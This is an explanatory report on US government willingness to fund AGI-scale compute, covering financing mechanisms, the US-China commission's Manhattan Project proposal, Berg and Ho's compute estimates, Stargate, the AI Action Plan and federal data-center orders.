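# US government willingness to fund AGI-scale compute: Manhattan Project proposals and federal policy

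## What counts as government funding, and how much AGI-scale compute costs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used that definition in November 2024 when it called for a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Companies that pursue AGI rely heavily on computing power, or "compute". A single large cluster of chips can now cost tens of billions of dollars, and some plans run to hundreds of billions. "AGI-scale compute" has no official threshold, but the term loosely covers the chips, buildings and power behind the largest training runs.

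Whether the US government is willing to fund AGI-scale compute depends a good deal on what counts as funding. It can buy a cluster outright or speed up the permit for someone else's, and people call both support.

### Why the largest training runs cost so much

Training is the stage at which a developer runs data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, over and over, until its outputs improve. Researchers measure the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's later Grok 3 at around 4 × 10²⁶, roughly twenty times as much. Their way of turning money into FLOP is simple enough to reuse:

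FLOP = dollars spent on chips × FLOP per second per dollar × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

An H100, the Nvidia chip Berg and Ho use as a unit, gives about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar, and twice that at a lower numerical precision. If a developer spends 80% of a $50 billion budget on hardware, runs the chips at the lower precision for 100 days and gets 40% of their peak speed, the training run uses about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to 300 times as much as GPT-4's. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30% more speed each year, so the same budget would buy more compute with newer chips.

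The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, which is easiest when they are all on one site, and a site large enough for an AGI-scale run needs as much electricity as a city. Berg and Ho estimate that a national project with the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), compared with an average of 5.7 GW for New York City. Their estimate looks low. Epoch AI, the research group that published their analysis, has since estimated in *The finances of AI* that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front. At that price, the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho consider would pay for about 19 GW of data centers over three years. Few places can supply even 1 or 2 GW. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that US companies go to states like Texas for this reason, where natural gas is abundant and the rules are lighter.

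The annual cost of the one-gigawatt site depends heavily on how long its equipment lasts. Running the site costs only $0.9 billion a year, but servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, and their owners write them off in a few years. Epoch AI spreads the purchase price over the life of the equipment and estimates a total of about $8.5 billion a year for the whole site. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A cluster is therefore unusual collateral for a loan, because its chips don't keep most of their value for decades as a bridge or a power station does.

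### One $50 billion cluster, supported in different ways

Private investors already finance clusters of this size. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, announced a $50 billion buildout, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly all of it to debt. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Other lenders put about $15.2 billion into five data centers. Anthropic does not own the chips or the buildings. Broadcom, a supplier that benefits when more of these chips are used, promised to cover part of the chip lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

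Suppose a company builds a cluster that also costs $50 billion, which would buy about 1.3 GW of capacity at Epoch AI's prices. Shareholders put in $10 billion and lenders $40 billion. After two years the company collapses, and the chips and buildings sell for $20 billion, leaving a loss of $30 billion. With no government involved, and ignoring interest and any earlier repayments, the shareholders lose their $10 billion and the lenders lose $20 billion. The kinds of federal support differ in who pays up front, who bears the loss, who owns the cluster, and whether Congress must act.

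| Support | Who pays at the start | Federal loss in the collapse | Owner of the cluster | Must Congress act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | Government, $50 billion | $30 billion | Government | Yes, by appropriation |
| Purchase contract | Shareholders and lenders | Little, if the government pays on delivery | Company | Yes, to fund the contract |
| Direct loan | Government, $40 billion; shareholders, $10 billion | $20 billion | Company | Yes, unless an existing program has room |
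| Loan guarantee | Lenders, $40 billion; shareholders, $10 billion | $20 billion | Company | Yes, unless an existing program has room |
| Tax relief (a 10% credit) | Shareholders and lenders; Treasury forgoes $5 billion | $5 billion | Company | Yes, for federal taxes |
| Equity stake of $5 billion | Government, $5 billion; other investors, $45 billion | $5 billion | Company, which the government partly owns | Yes for the money; the power to hold shares is in dispute |
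| Enabling support | Shareholders and lenders | Close to nothing | Company | Usually not |

Direct spending is the only form of funding in the table that resembles the Manhattan Project, and the one a president can least manage alone. Stiff (2020), in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, explains that the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, a law that allows an agency to spend on a stated purpose. An executive order can't replace one. A grant is a type of direct spending in which the government pays for the cluster and the company keeps it. Unless the terms gave the government a claim on the assets, it would recover none of its $50 billion from the sale.

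Under a purchase contract, the government's loss depends on how the project fails. Suppose federal agencies agree to buy all the cluster's computing time for five years at about $11 billion a year, roughly what a 1.3 GW site costs to own and run. If the company collapses after two years, the agencies have paid $22 billion and received two years of computing. They need a new supplier, but they haven't lost the price of the cluster. If the cluster works but the agencies have no use for it, the government must still pay up to $55 billion for computing it doesn't want. Lenders would like the government to take on this second risk, because a federal customer makes the company's income much safer.

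The Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing the government to pay before Congress has appropriated the money, unless another law allows it, according to *Antideficiency Act Background*. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has concluded that one law loosening these rules lets agencies use a single year's appropriation to contract for up to five years' needs. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing industry, also permits purchase commitments for national defense. Commitments above $50 million need prior authorization from Congress, though Press (2026) notes in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* that the president can waive this requirement to avert a shortage.

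A $40 billion loan requires the Treasury to hand over the money at signing, while a guarantee only requires it to repay the banks if the company can't. In the collapse, either one costs the government $20 billion. It recovers $20 billion of its own $40 billion loan, or it pays the banks $40 billion and collects $20 billion from the sale. For both, federal budget rules require agencies to estimate the expected loss over the life of the deal and budget for it at the outset, a sum known as the credit subsidy cost. The Department of Energy's *Credit Subsidy* gives the example of a $100 loan on which officials expect to get back $90, so the government budgets $10. At the same rate, the government would budget $4 billion to lend or guarantee $40 billion for the invented cluster.

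Congress can appropriate that $4 billion and cap the total a program may lend. But under the department's Title 17 energy program, borrowers may pay the subsidy cost themselves when appropriated funds run out. Such a program could then guarantee a loan without a new vote in Congress, provided the cluster qualified and the program had room under its cap.

The $4 billion estimate uses the official method, which discounts future payments at the interest rates on Treasury debt. A "fair value" estimate adds what private investors would charge for the risk of defaults caused by an economy-wide downturn. In *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027*, the Congressional Budget Office projects that $1.9 trillion of federal loans and guarantees will save the government $15.3 billion by the official method but cost it $51.9 billion at fair value. Defenders of the official method, whose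 case appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* (2025), argue that fair value counts amounts the government will never pay. For an AI cluster, fair value is the better measure because the company would most likely default in a general AI slump, when used chips would sell for little and tax receipts would also be falling.

The Anthropic deal gives a rough idea of what a guarantee is worth to the borrower. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest block of debt guaranteed by Broadcom, but wanted 8.5% on the part without a guarantee. On $40 billion of debt, that difference would save the borrower $1.1 billion a year. Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound on the guarantee's value, because the lenders with Broadcom's protection are also repaid first.

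The cost of tax relief is easy to overlook because it is spread so thinly. The 10% credit in the table is hypothetical, but state governments already give up a good deal of revenue. Epoch AI sets sales tax at zero in its cost model because most states exempt data center equipment. The government loses the revenue whether or not the cluster succeeds, and it gets no asset in return.

With an equity stake, by contrast, the government shares in the profit if things go well, but in a collapse shareholders lose their money before lenders do. A stake also may not fund any compute, because the company receives no new money if the government buys shares from existing investors. Some stakes give the government control without it investing any cash, such as the "golden share" with veto rights that it required before approving the sale of U.S. Steel. Fortune (2026) found that of the four agencies holding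 stakes in companies, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear statutory authority to own equity. Press argues that the Defense Department's purchases are probably unlawful on the grounds the department has offered so far, but acknowledges that it may have others.

The last kind of support is enabling support, meaning permits, land and grid access. It costs the Treasury almost nothing but can be worth billions. If the hypothetical cluster's chips sat idle for six months waiting for a grid connection, the delay would waste more than $5 billion, at $11 billion a year. Where Congress has already given agencies the power to lease federal land or issue permits, the president can direct them by executive order to use it faster. Enabling support is therefore the easiest kind for a president to offer and the weakest evidence that the government is willing to pay for compute.

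### Yardsticks

Berg and Ho define a "national project" as one that the US government starts, that pools private computing resources, and that spends a share of gross domestic product (GDP) similar to the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. They put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of GDP in a year, about $122 billion at 2025 GDP, and NASA's peak during Apollo at 0.8%, about $244 billion.

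The second figure covers all of NASA. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, puts Apollo's peak alone at 0.4%, the same as the Manhattan Project's. It also reports that Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, which would put the whole agency nearer 0.6%. So $244 billion is best read as the top of the range.

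Measuring budgets as a share of GDP shows how much of the country's output a project used, which adjusting for inflation does not. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion over five years. Even with inflation since then, that is less than Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a single one-gigawatt data center, but the economy of the 1940s was much smaller. Adjusting only for inflation also makes federal energy research, at $118 billion over 35 years, look bigger than the Manhattan Project or Apollo, though it never took more than about 0.1% of GDP in a year.

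Funding can also be measured as a share of federal spending, but war distorts this measure. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both peaked at 0.4% of GDP, but that was 1% of federal outlays for the Manhattan Project and 2.2% for Apollo, because federal spending was a much larger share of GDP during the war. GDP share is also limited, because it measures effort but not whether that effort would be enough to build AGI.

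Private spending on AI is already very large by these standards. Large US technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The report also cites a projection of close to $600 billion for AI investment within the United States in 2026. These amounts are about three and a half and five times the Manhattan Project figure. Company totals for 2026 are higher. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to get $720–740 billion, and *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports as much as $828 billion for five companies.

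Only part of this money pays for training. The company totals cover all capital spending worldwide, including Amazon's warehouses. Even the $420 billion figure probably excludes little of that spending, since Fitzgerald's figures imply that the same four companies' capital spending had reached an annual rate of over $450 billion by the third quarter of 2025. Much of the equipment runs finished models for customers or does ordinary cloud work, and Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the developers of the most advanced models.

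Spending by a single AI developer is a closer measure of what AGI-scale compute costs. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, a full year's spending would be almost $40 billion, about a third of the Manhattan Project yardstick. This figure also includes the cost of serving customers and of experiments that never become a finished model. Adding it to the technology companies' totals would count some spending twice, because part of what Anthropic pays is rent on equipment already included in those totals.

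## The proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

In November 2024, when private spending on AI was well below today's level, the US-China Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund an AGI program directly. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor China and the executive branch's dealings with it. Commission member Michael Kuiken says in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that it usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes an annual report. The commission can't spend money or pass laws. Its 2024 report made 32 recommendations, with the AGI program at the top of the list, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

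### What the commission asked for

In its *Recommendations*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urges Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and acquire AGI, and it names two steps. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to the goods that AI development depends on.

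A DX rating is the higher of two priority ratings that the government can put on orders under the Defense Production Act. Suppose a factory that makes large transformers has orders from a power company, an Army base and the AGI program, and can't deliver all of them on time. The Army's order, with the ordinary "DO" rating, goes ahead of the power company's. The AGI program's DX order goes ahead of both, and the factory must pass the same rating on to its steel and wire suppliers. Berg and Ho note that the Manhattan Project used a similar power, the AAA rating. A DX rating only moves an order up the queue, so by itself it costs the Treasury nothing, but the power company has to wait longer for its transformer.

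The commission did not specify the program's cost, lead agency, deadline or safety conditions, or who would own the clusters. Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, noted at the time that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. The cost to the government depends largely on who owns the clusters. Private lenders could still finance them if agencies bought computing time from companies, but if the government built them itself, it would pay about $38 billion up front per gigawatt at Epoch AI's prices.

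In the 1940s the government made these choices early. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, and the government owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, although companies such as Union Carbide and DuPont operated them. Officials hid the work even from most members of Congress, who voted for the money without knowing its purpose. The Army was the only customer, and it wanted a bomb, so success was easy to judge.

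Private companies already own the chips, employ the researchers and sell their models to the public, so a government AGI program would share people and equipment with commercial products, and secrets would be hard to keep. The goal is also much less clear than the original Manhattan Project's. The commission's definition requires human-level ability, but adds that AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could match most people long before it beat the best mathematician and the best trial lawyer. Without an agreed test, officials could declare success early or keep spending indefinitely.

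In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agree with the commission that the United States should lead in AGI, but they think the Manhattan Project was too narrow to be a good model. They prefer Apollo, which they describe as an effort by the whole of society. Apollo was more open, but it also had one customer and a goal that anyone could check, so using it as the model instead leaves most of the difficulties in place.

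### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

The idea had reached a wide audience five months earlier through *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He extrapolated growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that AI systems could then take over AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He expected the largest computing cluster to cost more than $1 trillion by 2030.

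Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would step in by 2027 or 2028 with what he called "the Project". He thought that startups couldn't protect AGI from foreign spies and that private companies shouldn't command it. He imagined something closer to a joint venture between the AI developers, the cloud companies and the government than to outright nationalization. The core researchers would work in a secure facility.

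The commission's contracts with AI and cloud companies would fit that arrangement, but its reasoning differs from Aschenbrenner's. He wanted the state involved mainly for security and control, and argued at length that AI companies must guard their models far better. The commission's recommendation is about money and priority in a race, and includes no security requirement for the companies it would fund.

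### The argument and its weak points

Taken together, the case for a state program rests on five claims:

1. AGI is near.
2. The first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage.
3. China is racing to build it.
4. Private money is too little or too slow to win the race.
5. A state program would be faster and safer.

AI has improved so quickly since 2024 that the claim that AGI is near needs less defense than it did then. But if AGI is very near, a new government program may be too late. Congress would have to appropriate the money, officials negotiate the contracts, and builders finish the site. Berg and Ho note that 16 months is normally considered very fast for building a large cluster, though xAI built Colossus in just over four. Supporters can reasonably reply that the program could start with chips AI companies already have, but it would then be closer to a forced or subsidized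 merger than to a building project.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner at the time, argued for a lasting advantage by telling Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. The atomic bomb is an awkward example of a lasting advantage because the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner would answer that AI is different because it can speed up its own development, so a lead of even a few months could become overwhelming. Whether a lead would last therefore depends largely on how fast AI research goes once AI does it, and on whether the leader can stop others from copying its models.

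*Two Loops* (2026), a working paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's own staff, suggests another reason a lead in AGI might not last. It describes how Chinese factories that use AI generate industrial data that nobody else has. Open models reduce the computing power needed for this, so China could build an advantage in manufacturing even if export controls limit its training runs. The first country to build AGI could therefore still fall behind in robotics.

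The claim that China is racing for AGI had the least support in 2024. Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military. On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the commission's evidence threadbare. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that government priorities and limits on the country's industry push Chinese developers to compete in other ways.

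Evidence from the commission's 2026 report fits that picture fairly well. *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that export controls are keeping the Chinese military behind. *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026), an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, adds that the commission found a "considerable" gap in China's computing power and attributed it mainly to those controls. The military wants the chips for weapons, command systems and logistics, which are serious uses of AI but not a national AGI program. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do name AGI as their goal, and Beijing could be hiding a larger effort. Even so, the gap gives the United States some time, and export controls cost far less than a Manhattan Project.

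Private funding now amounts to several times the Manhattan Project yardstick each year. It is also much harder to argue that the companies are moving too slowly. In September 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies backed a slowdown in AI development rather than asking the government to help them go faster, and the same month brought a White House accord on AI safety.

A supporter of the state program could answer that pledges are fragile, because each company has a reason to break its word if it thinks another will. The government could enforce a pause more easily if it had to stop one large training run instead of several. This is a good argument for public control, and one Aschenbrenner would recognize, but it fits poorly with the commission's proposal, whose stated purpose is to race.

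It is also doubtful that a state program would be safer. The physicist Tegmark (2024) called an AGI race a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*. On this view, the country that builds AGI first gains little if nobody knows how to control it. Government ownership wouldn't solve that problem by itself, though it could let officials wait for a solution if they were willing to.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that such a program would invite sabotage. If one country's monopoly on superintelligence would leave its rivals defenseless, the rivals have a strong reason to prevent it. They could start by spying, then use cyberattacks to quietly ruin a training run, and finally bomb the data center. They could easily find the program, since a site that uses several gigawatts can't be hidden. A government that announces a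 race to acquire AGI also makes a rival's decision to attack easier, because it removes any doubt about what the site is for. China could sabotage a private cluster just as easily, and would have the same reason to do so if it expected the cluster to produce AGI, but there is some doubt about the purpose of a cluster that a company builds to serve customers.

### What $244 billion a year would buy

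In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how much a national project might speed up AI development. They assumed that the government would spend $244 billion a year (their benchmark from the Apollo era) for three years, then use all the chips in a single 100-day training run.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside money for hardware | 80% of $244 billion | $195 billion a year |
| Buy chips for three years, with 30% more speed per dollar each year | $195 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) | As much speed as $779 billion buys in the first year |
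| Convert to peak speed | × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Use a lower numerical precision | × 2 | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Allow for the speed the chips really achieve | × 40% | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Run for 100 days | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The result is about 5,700 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 300 times that used to train Grok 3. Berg and Ho also estimated the compute from Nvidia's projected sales to US customers and got about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 is between the two estimates.

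Berg and Ho estimate that the project would be about two years ahead of the trend in training runs. An earlier Epoch AI study had considered whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year and reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. On that path, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would arrive in the spring of 2030, a little over two years after the national project's. If the fourfold growth is measured from Grok 3, released in February 2025, runs reach that size in early 2029, and the project's lead shrinks to just over one year. Berg and Ho acknowledge that extra funding might not achieve even this lead, because developers need time for smaller trial runs before they risk a very large one. A war over Taiwan, which could well be the reason for starting a national project, would also cut off much of the chip supply.

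Electricity is a bigger problem than Berg and Ho's estimate of 7.4 GW implies. They multiply the equipment's power draw by 40%, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. But a chip running at 40% of its peak speed uses much more than 40% of its maximum power, because it also uses energy while moving data and waiting for other chips. Without that reduction, the same cluster needs 18.5 GW, more than three times New York City's average demand. The real figure would probably be somewhat lower, since equipment rarely draws its full rated power, but the grid connection has to be large enough for the peaks.

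Berg and Ho expected power not to be the main obstacle. They pointed to 8.8 GW of newly planned gas generation due in 2027, which would cover a demand of 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. They also considered expanding the sites already planned at Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania. At 7.4 GW, the extra power would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 GW, the shares rise to about 10% and 29%. The generators would still cost far less than the chips, at perhaps $20 billion if Berg and Ho's estimate of $8 billion grows in proportion. Time is a tighter constraint than money, because power plants above 3 GW have historically taken about five years to build. The project could spread the training run over several sites, or the government could use its emergency powers to take electricity from existing plants, which would be far less popular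 than paying for new ones.

Since Berg and Ho published their estimate, private spending has passed the budget they assumed. Even in 2025, they noted that US companies were already on course to spend roughly that amount, $244 billion a year, on Nvidia's AI hardware. Companies would therefore have bought most of the national project's chips anyway, and the project would mainly bring them under one organization. Berg and Ho estimate that this pooling would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four to five times, even with no extra electricity. When training runs grow fourfold a year, that increase equals about a year of progress.

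Pooling chips is therefore the main thing a state project could now add, but it has drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. Many of the chips serve paying customers or run other developers' experiments, and that work would have to stop or move elsewhere. The chips are also spread across many sites and come in several designs, which makes a single training run harder. A merged project would also lose the competition between companies that try different methods.

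The commission's two steps wouldn't pool much compute anyway. A DX rating gives the government priority for new chips, but it doesn't transfer the ones that Google or Microsoft already own. The government could contract with the companies, paying them to combine their clusters. If they refused, Congress would have to consider compelling them, which the commissioners didn't propose.

### The commission's later reports

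In February 2025, Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) featured an interview about the recommendation with Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair. But the commission didn't repeat it in any of its public technology recommendations that November. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes tighter export controls, under which Chinese customers could rent the most advanced chips through the cloud but not buy them. It also sets a national goal for quantum computing, "Quantum First" by 2030, with "significant funding" but again no dollar figure.

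Recommendation 8 on the 2025 list, on competition with China in advanced technology, refers readers to a classified annex. The annex could contain a new AGI proposal or something else, such as a plan to counter chip smuggling, so the public list doesn't prove that the commissioners gave up the idea of a Manhattan Project.

In 2025 the commissioners still favored public funding for industry. They asked Congress for a new body to finance domestic industry through loans, equity stakes and purchase guarantees, along with grants and loan guarantees for strategic sectors. They also proposed a government-owned drone factory run by a private contractor, the same arrangement used for the Manhattan Project's plants. Their AGI proposal had been less specific about ownership.

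The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, devotes a chapter to China's efforts to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes its 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI program. On AI, it lists security reviews for Chinese open models in sensitive uses and a rule that would make exporters of advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. Like the DX rating, the rule would steer scarce chips toward American buyers without the government paying for any.

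By November 2026, Schriver was the commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair. Both had earlier discussed the AGI program with Axios. The Department of Energy had meanwhile adopted the Manhattan Project comparison for the Genesis Mission, its program to apply AI to science.

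## Federal help for privately financed compute: Stargate and the AI Action Plan

Two months after the commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project, President Trump introduced Stargate, a private venture to build data centers for OpenAI. He announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day in office. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) sets out a plan to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Spread evenly, that is $125 billion a year, slightly more than Berg and Ho's figure for the Manhattan Project's peak. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Stargate's chairman, said at the event that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that artificial superintelligence would follow, Fortune (2025) reported.

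### Stargate's money

The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for the financing and OpenAI for operations. SoftBank was to borrow part of the first $100 billion from outside lenders, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025).

The US government pledged no money to Stargate, but Trump offered help with electricity. At the Stargate announcement, he said he would use emergency declarations to help the companies build their own power plants. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before. Emergency powers can't fund a cluster, but they can shorten reviews or force an old power plant to stay open.

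Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, wrote on X within hours that the partners didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Musk was wrong. When reporters asked Trump about it, he said he hoped the partners had the money and added that the government wasn't putting up any.

Stargate's $500 billion was an intended investment rather than an existing fund. Developers usually finance data centers one site at a time, borrowing against the rent from a customer's long lease. Some of Stargate also predated the announcement. Data Center Dynamics reported that the first site was probably Oracle's existing project in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle was leasing from the developer Crusoe.

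By September 2025 part of the Abilene campus was running, and SoftBank (2025) put Stargate's planned capacity at nearly 7 GW, with over $400 billion of investment in three years. In July 2026 ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reported an industry assessment that the project faced serious risks. But in November Oracle announced that it had all the funding it needed for its current round of investment, including money from its suppliers (ServerNews, *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*, 2026).

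Much of the capacity is still under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes one unfinished site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI expects the site to hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by late 2028, nearly a fifth of what Berg and Ho imagined for a national project. Musk was probably right that the partners didn't have the cash in January 2025, but they have since raised a great deal from lenders, investors and suppliers.

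### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan recommends actions to agencies and has no legal force of its own. Its infrastructure chapter has no dollar figures (ETO AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, unofficial copy).

Several of the recommendations concern the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions before taking them. A "categorical exclusion" exempts a type of action from detailed study because it normally does little harm. FAST-41, a separate procedure, puts different agencies' reviews of a project on one public timetable.

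| Area | What the plan recommends | Effect on money |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | New categorical exclusions for data centers; wider use of FAST-41 | Lowers private costs by saving time |
| Permits | A possible nationwide permit for work that affects wetlands and streams; lighter air, water and cleanup rules | Lowers private costs, once agencies change the rules |
| Federal land | Agencies look for sites that suit large data centers and their power plants | Lowers private costs; the government may earn rent |
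| Grid | Keep existing power plants open, get more from existing lines, connect reliable new plants quickly | No federal money; electricity customers may pay |
| Chip manufacturing | The Commerce Department keeps supporting chip factories, with fewer conditions | Spends money, but Congress appropriated it in 2022 |
| High-security data centers | Defense, intelligence and other agencies write security standards and make more use of classified computing | Only instructs agencies; any purchases come later |

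The stated purpose of the high-security data centers is to run models on the government's most sensitive data, which takes far less computing than a record training run, although the centers sound like the nearest thing to a public AGI cluster. In a separate chapter, the White House asks the Defense Department to seek agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers in a national emergency. That priority would be similar to what a DX rating gives the government.

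### Two presidents' orders

Trump signed the executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) on the day the plan came out. It covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity demand for AI, along with the factories and power equipment they depend on. A project qualifies if it passes the 100 MW mark, has at least $500 million committed by its sponsor, protects national security, or is chosen by one of four cabinet secretaries. At Epoch AI's prices, a 100 MW data center costs about $3.8 billion, so the dollar threshold matters mainly for suppliers, such as factories that make electrical transformers.

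Trump also told the secretary of commerce to launch an initiative to support these projects financially. The order lists loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and "offtake agreements" (purchase contracts) among the possible tools, which cover nearly every kind of support short of owning the cluster. This is evidence that the administration would consider paying, but the order provides no budget. It is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the secretary can use only the money and powers that Congress has already provided.

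Another clause makes federal money easier to accept. A loan or grant can trigger a NEPA review if it gives an agency substantial control over the project. Under the order, agencies presume that it doesn't when federal support is less than half of the total cost. For a $50 billion cluster, the presumption would apply to federal support of less than $25 billion. The developer could still face a review for another reason, such as a wetlands permit.

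The order revoked one that President Biden had signed on January 14, 2025, in his last week in office. Under Biden's order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), the Defense and Energy departments would each try to find at least three sites, choose developers by competition and lease them the land. The target was full operation by the end of 2027. Developers would pay market rent and cover the cost of environmental reviews, power lines and the eventual dismantling of the site. Biden (2025) promised that the plan would impose no new costs on American families.

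In return for the use of federal land, Biden asked developers to buy enough new clean power to match their consumption hour by hour, meet federal security standards, and cooperate with the government's AI Safety Institute on testing their models for national security risks. They also had to plan to offer spare computing to startups. Trump kept the offer of land but dropped these conditions, as well as the blanket rule that developers bear every cost.

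### Who pays at Portsmouth

The Energy Department's Portsmouth site in Pike County, Ohio, is a former uranium enrichment plant. In April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, the department published a list of 16 federal sites where it might invite companies to build data centers. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* notes that the list included Portsmouth. The government spent very little to choose the site but has spent a lot to clean it up. It had to do the cleanup anyway, so the expense isn't a payment to the data center, though its developer benefits. Department of Energy (2026) links the reuse of the cleaned land to Trump's July 2025 order.

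That developer is SB Energy, a SoftBank company, which broke ground in March 2026 on a planned 10 GW campus. Sources disagree about how much of the campus is on federal land. The Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) places it on leased land at the federal site. In a permitting notice, SB Energy put the data center on about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land. OpenAI (2026) describes a mixture of the two. The department's March announcement doesn't give the rent, and without it we can't judge whether the lease is a bargain.

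Federal help with permits is easier to see. In June 2026 the campus became the first project in FAST-41's category for advanced computing, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. The Army Corps of Engineers leads the reviews and aims to finish the main ones in late December. Environmental laws still apply, and in July Ohio's regulator found a water-quality application incomplete.

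SB Energy will build and own the data centers. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease on about 8 GW of computing capacity, but it pays rent on each part only once that part is ready. Lenders therefore face years of risk that OpenAI will fail, and the chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to take on much of that risk. For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed a value of $10 billion for the lease on one building, and OpenAI stopped paying and a new tenant's lease was worth only $6 billion, Nvidia would pay the $4 billion difference. Its payments for the first 4.25 GW could reach $105 billion. OpenAI has promised to pay Nvidia back, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. A federal loan guarantee would protect lenders in much the same way, but Nvidia has its own reason to take the risk, because the campus will use only its chips.

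The chips are the largest expense. SB Energy's customers supply their own servers and semiconductors, according to the investor site Quartr, so OpenAI or its financiers must pay for them. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, cites a report that the campus will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The total cost may approach $500 billion, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks For $500B Data Center Campus On Federal Land*.

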